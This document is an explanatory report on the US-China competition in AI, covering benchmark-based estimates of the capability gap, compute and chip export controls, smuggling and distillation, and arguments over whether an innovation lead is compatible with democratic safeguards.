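# The AI Competition between the United States and China, and Whether an Innovation Lead Can Be Combined with Democratic Safeguards

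## What are the AI race and democratic safeguards?

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and to use it in their economies, governments and armed forces. Politicians and journalists usually call this the AI race. American companies are ahead, but Chinese companies are close enough behind that people in Washington argue about what the United States should give up to stay ahead. The argument is largely about democratic safeguards: safety rules for the companies that develop AI, limits on what the state may do with it, and the courts, legislatures, press and public that enforce both.

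### The technology

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term similarly, while *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists rival meanings. Some writers count only models whose abilities could severely endanger the public, some governments set the threshold at a fixed amount of computing power, and some critics think the word is hype. The choice of definition affects who seems to be ahead, since a cheaply trained model may match the best in ability and still fall below a government's threshold.

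Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Developers often measure it in floating point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic a chip performs. Chips are physical goods, and few factories can make the best ones, so a government can restrict compute more easily than ideas or code.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that other people can then reuse, modify or adapt the model. The developer cannot take it back. A company that keeps its weights private sells access instead, and can cut off a customer or withdraw the model.

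Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its own models. The company first trained a large model, R1, partly by rewarding it for correct final answers in mathematics and coding, then used R1's output to teach smaller models to reason. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the smaller models came from two open-weight families, Qwen and Llama, and the Qwen ones needed about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek found that the distilled models beat small models it had trained directly by reward. A company can also distill a rival's model, and if it collects enough answers, it can narrow the gap without repeating all of the rival's work.

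### How the rivalry arose

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan for AI. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China aimed to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The council also acknowledged that China lacked, among other things, original results in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and enough first-rate researchers.

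Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in a defence law for 2019. The commission issued its 756-page final report on 1 March 2021, according to The War Zone's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* (2021). Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They judged China a peer in many areas of AI and already the leader in some applications. They asked for $40 billion for federal AI research. They also asked for perhaps $35 billion for American chip factories, because a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. Several commissioners came from the technology industry,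 which stood to gain from this spending.

The United States next tried to hold China back by introducing export controls. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Its Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that China was using such chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and track its own citizens. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) reported that the bureau also linked the rules to a remark by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, about the need to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. From then on, a large lead was itself a goal of American policy.

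In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, along with a free chat assistant. *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, 2025) reported that within days the assistant had passed ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, and that on Monday 27 January Nvidia, the American chip designer, lost $593 billion in market value, a one-day record for any company on Wall Street. DeepSeek's researchers had written that they spent less than $6 million training an earlier model, V3, on a less capable type of Nvidia chip. Investors reasoned that if this was enough, the world might need far fewer chips. The cost was DeepSeek's own figure, and at least one fund manager thought the selloff was an overreaction, though his firm held almost a million Nvidia shares. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, called R1 AI's "Sputnik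 moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957, and President Trump, a week into his second term, called it a "wakeup call".

The Trump administration published its AI strategy, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", on 23 July 2025. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summed up its goal as American supremacy in the race with China. The plan's opening lines, reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), compare the task to the space race. The plan has three parts, covering innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. The first item under innovation is removing "red tape and onerous regulation".

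Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, then met three times in 2026. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals in the first meeting, held in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, though a Chinese spokesman said in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) that the two leaders had agreed to government talks on AI. In Washington in September they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House added that both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence", which is why some American officials now speak of SI. The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, produced an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump,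 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The rivalry continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to tighten the chip restrictions again. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides still disagreed over chips and export controls. When Bessent announced the military understanding in an interview, he also said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet a fourth time in Miami in mid-December.

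### Three kinds of safeguard

In this debate, "safeguards" can mean any of three things, and people do not always notice when they switch between them.

The most familiar safeguards are safety rules for developers. A government can require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities, protect its weights from theft, or report accidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, required developers of the largest models, measured by training compute, to give the federal government their safety test results. Trump repealed it in his first week back in office. *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomes the repeal as a break with "fear-based" policy. Companies also make their own safety commitments, which are promises to test, secure, delay or withhold models that are too risky. *International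 AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these often take an if-then form: if a model reaches a stated level of capability, the company will take stated precautions. A company can change such a promise whenever it likes, unless a law prevents it.

Other safeguards limit the state's own use of AI. Governments can use AI to watch crowds, decide who receives a benefit, or choose targets in war, and rules about what OpenAI or DeepSeek must test don't prevent this. One such limit is the principle that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Schmidt and Work wanted others, including standards to protect privacy and democratic norms for the use of AI in national security. NSCAI's earlier *Draft Final Report* (2021) has a chapter on upholding democratic values.

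Courts, legislatures, a free press, and voters are also safeguards, because they hold both companies and the state to account. Without them, the other safeguards depend on the goodwill of the people they are supposed to restrain. Congress, for example, created the 2021 commission by law, and the commission's members told the government, publicly and at length, that it was not ready.

China has safety rules for developers, but it has no binding limits on the state and no independent institutions to enforce such limits. In 2017 the State Council wanted AI laws, ethical norms and a capacity for "AI security assessment" in place by 2025. Rapley (2026) writes in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* that Beijing has since created a formal framework of rules for AI at home, and that in many respects it takes the dangers more seriously than Washington does. Yet in the same 2017 plan,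 the council also wanted AI that could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" to help maintain social stability. American officials, who have an interest in making China look bad, call this repression and surveillance, and the Chinese government's own words partly support them. No independent court, opposition party or free press can tell the Chinese Communist Party to stop, so Xi can also drop his commitment on military decisions whenever he wants.

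Safety and democracy are therefore separate matters. A state can strictly examine chatbots while spying freely on its citizens, and a democracy with strong courts may have few rules for AI developers. This distinction limits what the evidence can show. If Chinese companies make rapid progress under Chinese AI rules, that is some reason to think that rules for developers need not stop innovation, but it is not evidence of how a free press or a limit on surveillance would affect innovation. Likewise, a finding that safety tests delay an American model by a few weeks has no bearing on whether American police should need a warrant to use it.

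### Three claims and four answers

Most arguments about safeguards and the race depend on three claims, and it is possible to accept one of them and reject the next.

One assumption is that the lead matters. The White House's *AI Action Plan* web page states, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". Economic and security benefits are supposed to follow. The plan itself, as CNAS reprinted it, describes the benefits as economic and "military". But a lead could be worth little, for example if the follower can copy each advance soon after it appears. *Beyond the Binary* describes open-weight models catching up with closed ones in only a few months. If a lead is worth less, there is less reason to sacrifice anything for it.

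Another claim is that an open and competitive system produces the innovation lead. Schmidt and Work wrote that "competition will speed up innovation" and also called the contest with China "a values competition". The State Council credited the socialist system with an ability to concentrate the country's forces on large undertakings. But the contrast is less clear than either side suggests. The council also listed "market-dominant" among its basic principles and left companies to choose their own technical direction, while Schmidt and Work wanted public spending on the scale of the interstate highways. China might also have a good deal of competition between firms with little political freedom.

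The last claim concerns the effect of safeguards, and people disagree about whether they help or hinder a country in the race. Safety tests take time and staff, and a rival can use the delay. But generals and hospitals may refuse to use a system that nobody has tested. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* reflects both concerns. Its section on innovation begins with removing red tape, but also calls for a system of AI evaluations and for research into how to control AI and make it robust. So even an administration that campaigns against regulation does not think all safety work slows innovation. People still disagree about which safeguards cause delay, how much, and whether the delay is large compared with the lead.

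People combine these claims into four main answers. The Trump administration and its allies at R Street would remove restraints to win, since they think the lead is valuable and regulation endangers it. Schmidt and Work would pursue the lead while keeping safeguards, because they doubt that AI will favour democracy unless democracies shape its use. Others would have the two countries slow down together, a policy known as pacing, so that safety work can keep up with AI's growing capabilities. Rapley expects Beijing to refuse on the ground that Americans are free to stop their own AI if they fear it. Finally, some think the question itself is mistaken because it misdescribes the race.

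Rapley belongs to this last camp. He compares the United States to a sprinter and China to a marathon runner: Washington wants to reach superintelligence first, while Beijing is in a longer contest. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a podcast episode with the analysts Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman, also starts from the view that the two countries have different strategies. Vashistha (2026) objects in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how the two powers build, test and govern the technology. China's 2017 plan gives the marathon comparison some support, since much of it is about diffusion, the spread of AI through factories, hospitals, cities and the armed forces. But the State Council also wanted China to occupy "the commanding heights of AI technology" by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with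 being content to let another country get there first.

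## Who is ahead, and by how much?

American companies have the most capable models in late 2026, and the United States leads by much more on chips and private investment. China is ahead in robots and research papers, and its open-weight models have many users abroad, including some American companies. Arguments about the size of the lead are usually about the gap between the best models. Estimates made during 2026 range from about six weeks to nine months, and much of the spread comes from differences in how people measure the gap.

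### How a score becomes a lead in months

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as science questions or software bugs to repair. No single benchmark covers everything, so the research group Epoch AI combines many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As the commentator scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, each benchmark gets a difficulty (the ability a model needs to score 50%) and a slope (how sharply scores rise with ability). A statistical fit then finds the ability that best predicts each model's scores. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, uses the same kind of scale. An extra 400 points on CAISI's scale multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that had solved half of a set of tasks would solve about 91%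 of them.

There are two ways to convert a gap in points to months. The first is to find when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025, scores 145 on the ECI. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had just missed that score on 31 March, and OpenAI's o3 passed it on 16 April, so Kimi was about seven months behind. The second is to divide the gap by the frontier's rate of progress, which Epoch AI puts at 14 points a year since September 2024. The best American model in early November 2025 scored about 150, so the gap was about five points, or a little over four months. The two results differ because American scores rose quickly in the spring of 2025 and more slowly after that.

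Both calculations measure a backward-looking gap. Estimating how long an American advantage will last requires forecasting the forward-looking gap, which is the time until China matches today's best American model. The forward-looking gap can be much longer than the backward-looking one.

### The gap between the best models

In data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For 2026, Epoch AI has compared open-weight models with closed ones and found an average lag of four months, or eight ECI points. This is only a rough guide to the national gap, though the strongest open-weight models have mostly been Chinese. At the older rate of progress, 14 points a year, eight points would take nearly seven months, so a four-month lag implies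 that the frontier has lately been rising by about 24 points a year. The lead in months can therefore shrink while the difference in ability stays the same.

CAISI's estimates of the gap are somewhat longer. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, a worse result than DeepSeek's own technical report had suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluated a newer model, released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December. On hacking tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier, in February.

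CAISI is part of a government that wants America to be ahead, but it published its scores, and they help explain why people reach such different conclusions about the gap. On GPQA Diamond, a public test of graduate-level science, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 92.9%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model must rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. The gap may be smaller on GPQA Diamond because good models get similar scores on a test they find easy, and because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. CAISI switched off some of the American models' safeguards to find their maximum ability, so ordinary customers faced a smaller gap than the one CAISI measured.

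The same bunching makes percentage gaps hard to interpret. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7%. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence estimates of 9% in May and 6% in June. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3% and called it the lowest on record. Converting any of these figures into months requires knowing how fast scores rise on the test used.

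The argument intensified on 16 July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that it had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that China lagged by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Kimi K3 came third on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, and scaling01 calculated a gap of only 1.2 to 1.6 months.

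But 58% of that index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is strongest. scaling01 used early results to compute an ECI score, and got a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months and a forward-looking gap of about 11 months before Chinese models match Mythos Preview. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* noted that this unofficial score falls exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that Kimi K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest mathematics problems in Epoch's FrontierMath test. British and American government testers found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The evidence from the summer seems to best support an American lead of four to six months in general ability,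 with web design as an exception.

All these estimates use release dates, which may hide part of the American lead. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February, but selected partners got it only on 7 April, and it never went on general sale. But hacking ability spread faster than the 11-month forecast. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that in September, five months after Mythos Preview appeared, an American developer found Zhipu's newest open-weight model about as good as Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. The chairmen concluded that the assumed six-month lag "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. They want Congress to act against Chinese models, and the developer competes with Zhipu, so both had reason to stress the danger. By 27 November, however, Ahmed (2026) was reporting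 in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

### Compute and chip production

The American lead is much larger in compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay that favours safety rules, estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China and that the ratio is growing. The gap comes from chip production. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper calling for tighter export controls, cites an analysis of company roadmaps which found that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The United States also has chips designed by Google and Amazon.

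China's factories lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they can't make large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. But American companies don't make all of this themselves. Anthropic also credits firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so the lead in chip production belongs to an alliance and depends heavily on Taiwan.

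A lead in compute can be converted into years. Suppose the compute used to train frontier models grows *g*-fold each year, and the leader has *R* times as much as the follower. The follower reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, where *g*ᵗ = *R*, so *t* = ln *R* / ln *g*. If compute grows fourfold a year, a tenfold advantage is a lead of about 1.7 years. Astral Codex Ten gives one to two years for the same advantage, which implies growth of between threefold and tenfold a year.

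The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast how much compute each country would add in 2026 under different policies, and Astral Codex Ten reports the results. Without chip smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. Smuggling at the usual rate would reduce the ratio to ten, and large legal chip sales on top of that would reduce it to about two. In one scenario with very heavy exports, China would add more than America. Applying the formula to the main scenarios gives the following leads.

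| Compute added in 2026, US to China | Lead if compute grows threefold a year | Fourfold | Fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 to 1 (no smuggling) | 3.1 years | 2.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 to 1 (with smuggling) | 2.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 2 to 1 (with large chip sales) | 0.6 years | 0.5 years | 0.4 years |

The figures are oversimplified. The scenarios count only the chips added in a single year, not each country's whole stock, and a country does not put all its chips into one training run. American companies divide theirs among several competing labs and use some for other purposes, such as answering customers' questions. The formula also wrongly treats compute as the only thing that improves models. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot trained in 2025, scores 19 ECI points higher than OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, although Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about a fifth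 as much compute to train it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent gains have come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of training models. He also wrote that outsiders have typically overestimated the compute behind Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In May, Anthropic had written that most gains had historically come from using more compute. The two statements are easier to reconcile if compute matters partly because researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better methods. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

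If better methods spread quickly to both countries, a compute advantage gives the leader less time than the table suggests. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and better methods make each chip three times as useful each year. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and a tenfold advantage amounts to a lead of 11 months instead of 20. If the leader can keep its methods secret, the advantage lasts longer. According to Astral Codex Ten, rivals soon copy or steal most advances, which would help explain how China stays within months of the frontier while its compute is apparently years behind.

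### Capital, talent and energy

Stanford's AI Index put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion and counted 50 notable American models against 30 Chinese ones, according to Caixin Global. Private investment is a poor measure of what China spends. The House Homeland Security Committee found that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute allow Chinese developers to sustain heavy losses. Private investors in China also back AI developers. CAISI reported that the stock market valued Z.ai at $65 billion in July 2026, although the company's 2025 revenue was only $105 million.

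On talent, the index credited China with 41% of top research papers and the lead in publications overall. Paper counts are a poor measure of companies, because labs don't publish methods they want to keep secret. Still, few people doubt the quality of China's researchers, and even Anthropic, which has an incentive to play down its rivals, calls them world-class. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, adds that America has three companies at the frontier while China has a changing group of dozens, so a setback at one Chinese lab need not slow the others much.

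China probably has the advantage in energy. Anthropic describes China's energy supply as "abundant and cheap", and Astral Codex Ten cites solar power as an example of infrastructure China builds faster than the United States. Cheap electricity lets a company run less efficient chips, or more of them, but it cannot replace chips the company doesn't have. China's energy would therefore help it more if the chip shortage ended.

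### Use at home and abroad

The evidence on domestic adoption is weaker. China leads in robots, according to Caixin Global. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the survey found Chinese AI impressive in the physical world. Beijing also has a national programme, AI+, to spread the technology through the economy. Astral Codex Ten calls China's approach "fast follow", meaning that China accepts slightly worse models and puts them into factories, drones and public services sooner. The lead in robots shows that China is strong in manufacturing, but it is little evidence of how well Chinese offices and hospitals use chatbots.

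China's open-weight models have spread abroad because they are cheap and easy to alter. Axios reported that Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and ranked above it in Arena's test of text answers. The House Homeland Security Committee studied why American companies choose Chinese models, using documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. It found that the models are widely used across the economy and that no American open-weight model competes at the price and performance customers want. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that America's focus on frontier models may be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

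Download counts cannot settle who is ahead because they do not measure use. A company can download a model once, rename it and build it into a product with millions of users, while a hobbyist can download the same model and never open it. Anthropic, which sells closed models, argues that businesses still use Chinese open-weight models less than closed ones, and that Chinese labs now keep some of their best work private. The committee also found that the terms of access are changing. New licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, which suggests that its aim is not only to give technology away.

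### How export controls work

American export controls require sellers to get a government licence before shipping certain chips or chipmaking machines to China. Under the October 2022 rules, a chip needed a licence only if it reached two thresholds, one for how much arithmetic it could do and one for how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed the A800 and H800 for China, which were still powerful but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed this gap by dropping the data exchange test and adding one for a chip's performance relative to its area.

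Nvidia then designed the weaker H20. The Trump administration blocked it in April 2025 and reversed itself that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. The Commerce Department wrote this into its rules in January 2026. The policy had begun as an effort to keep the largest possible lead, but it had become partly a source of income, and America had moved towards the Institute for Progress's scenario of large sales. How far it moved depends on how many H200s Nvidia delivers.

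The latest change, by contrast, added limits on Chinese access to advanced American chips. The US government announced them on 16 November 2026, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported. They took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the rule requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing power from such chips in data centres outside China. Earlier rules covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

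### Smuggling, rented data centres and distillation

Chinese companies have had several ways around the controls, the crudest of which is smuggling. According to Anthropic, American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic also cites government and press reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. Astral Codex Ten describes Singapore and Malaysia as the main smuggling routes. It blames weak enforcement partly on the Bureau of Industry and Security's budget for chip controls, about $50 million a year, and adds that chip companies have little reason to ask where their products end up.

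Renting was simpler and, until November, usually legal. A Chinese company could use chips in a Southeast Asian data centre over the internet. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their leading models this way, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. The new rule is meant to stop this, and people close to Moonshot told The Business Times that losing overseas compute entirely could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Even if each new model were as good as before, the company would fall further behind between releases. A company that is five months behind on release day, and publishes nothing else before its next model, is 11 months behind just before that model comes out if it releases every six months, and 17 months behind if it releases every 12. Other Chinese labs would release models during some of that time, unless they had lost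 their compute too.

Distillation lets Chinese labs gain the abilities of American models without using American chips. A lab opens thousands of accounts under false names and uses them to collect a strong model's answers. Anthropic, which reports these "distillation attacks", would benefit commercially if the government stopped them. But the House Homeland Security Committee also says that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models.

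Nobody knows how much of China's progress comes from distillation. scaling01 noticed that Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, and offered distillation as one explanation. Other explanations are that catching up is easier than leading, that Chinese labs may have tuned their models to a well-known index, and that the fastest two may have been lucky. Better evidence came in November, when an anonymous source told The Business Times that American safeguards against distillation had helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The source also expected the new chip limits to push the launch into 2027.

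Anthropic predicted in May that America could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed off both illicit compute and distillation. Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's forecast of slower releases fit this prediction, but one late model and one forecast are weak evidence for a two-year lead. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China could do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggling, distillation and spying. If China gets a lot from the United States in these ways, a slowdown by American companies would slow China as well, since it would have less to copy. A gap measured while both sides race would then be a poor guide to what would happen in a slowdown.

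### Should the United States sell chips to China?

Nvidia says it should. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that if American companies leave the Chinese market, Huawei will take it over, use the revenue to improve its chips, and draw the world's programmers to its software. Nvidia also says the chips on offer are too far behind its best to change the balance. The company would earn billions from these sales. Its opponents have interests too. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that would buy the chips and needs chips itself.

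Astral Codex Ten answers the second argument by noting that the chip under discussion when the Institute for Progress made its forecast offered more performance for the money than any other on the market. A buyer who can get enough second-best chips can do without the best ones. While supplies are short, each chip sold to China is also one that an American company cannot use, so a sale can narrow the ratio both by adding to China's supply and by reducing America's.

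The argument that controls push China towards self-reliance is harder to dismiss. They give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei even when its chips are worse, and guaranteed customers help a young industry grow. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls began, and quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that imports would slow the country's efforts. Astral Codex Ten adds that China has repeatedly bought foreign technology and learned to make it anyway. These replies show that China would pursue its own chips without the controls, but not that it would do so at the same speed. Huawei's falling share doesn't settle the question either, because Huawei's output can still grow while dropping from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's if Nvidia's output more than doubles.

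Some people also claim that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient. GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November, offers some support. The model has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. But this is the company's claim about its own product, and its larger model is still behind schedule. Astral Codex Ten finds no evidence that Chinese models use compute more efficiently overall. It also points out that people who believe scarcity helps China never recommend it for America.

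Both sides could be partly right, because they are talking about different periods. According to Astral Codex Ten, China itself expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. If the controls shorten that to eight, they still hold China back for most of a decade, but America then faces a stronger competitor. That trade-off looks good to someone who expects the decisive advances in AI before 2030, but less so to someone who expects them in the 2040s.

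## Why would it matter which country leads?

In June 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI, ranking it above safety and job losses (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Bessent helps run both AI policy and economic relations with China, and he was speaking a few weeks before a summit, so he had reason to sound tough. But people outside the government have explained in detail what China could do with a lead. Others think trying to win is the greater danger.

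### The case for staying ahead

Anthropic makes the fullest recent case that it matters which country leads, in its May 2026 paper on 2028 and in essays by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company has a commercial stake in the answer, but its reasons are worth considering separately because some are much stronger than others.

The most original argument concerns repression. A dictator needs soldiers, police officers and informers, and some of them will refuse to carry out the worst orders. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI would remove this limit. It could read a whole country's messages, list the people who disagree with the government even if they have never said so openly, and direct armed drones to follow them. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications.

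AI could also shift the military balance. Anthropic expects China to deploy a new ability, such as coordinating a swarm of drones, within weeks. Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would deter a country with far better AI, which might locate its enemy's submarines or disable the satellites that detect a launch. He admits that either may prove impossible but doesn't want to rely on that.

The other reasons are less direct. AI could speed up research on chips, biotechnology and new materials, so a country that leads in AI might soon lead in those fields too. The leader could also shape the rules and habits that other countries adopt along with its technology. And a comfortable lead would give American companies time to be careful. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that if the two countries were evenly matched, "basically nothing" would stop either from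 pushing ahead.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already made much of this case in "Situational Awareness", a series of essays published in June 2024. He predicted that countries with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would have "complete dominance" over those without it (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2025). He also argued that America could "cash in" some of a healthy lead to get safety right (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Later in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks.

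Anthropic uses two scenarios to show what it hopes an American lead would achieve. In the good one, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and disrupted distillation. By 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and democracies use that time to set rules. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts AI to work in its economy and armed forces faster than the United States does, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI from their data centres across poorer countries.

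In the bad scenario, the gap between models is roughly what it is now. Anthropic therefore wants a lead longer than any 2026 estimate of the current one, which is much more than just staying ahead.

### From a better model to national power

Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of his argument incomplete. Bauschard asks what the lead is in, how long it would last, and whether the other side could counter it. For example, America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories and hospitals.

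Repression at home hardly depends on a lead. A model a year behind America's may well be good enough for a government that wants to read its citizens' messages. Amodei warns that even if no country could overpower the others, each autocracy could still use AI to repress its own people. An American lead would help people in China only if Washington used it to keep these tools from Beijing or to make Beijing stop using them, which is far more ambitious than having the best model. Limits on chips might help more, since monitoring a billion people takes a lot of compute.

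Military power, too, depends on more than models. As Bauschard points out, someone has to find the minerals for a drone, build it, train a unit to use it and get it to the battlefield. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who now works for a security company, writes in The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won’t be won by the best model* that once models are "good enough", the advantage moves to whoever deploys them fastest and connects them to command systems.

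Hacking is the main exception, because a software attack requires no manufacturing. Anthropic gives its own model, Mythos Preview, as an example. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to find and exploit flaws in American infrastructure before anyone else had the same ability. Instead, American organisations had that ability first, with a lead of about five months. The makers of the Firefox browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in April than in the whole of 2025, so a lead of a few months was useful for defence. There is no public sign that the lead changed the military balance, although successful spying would not be public.

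The claim about research has a similar limit. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues note that a brilliant idea must still go through procurement and production. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work on a new technology *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then runs 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*) times as fast. If 60% of the work is design and analysis, and an American model does that part ten times as fast as before and a Chinese model five times, the American project runs 2.2 times as fast and the Chinese one 1.9 times. The American project takes only about 12% less time than the Chinese one, even though the American model is twice as fast. Faster robots could speed up the remaining work, and China leads in robots.

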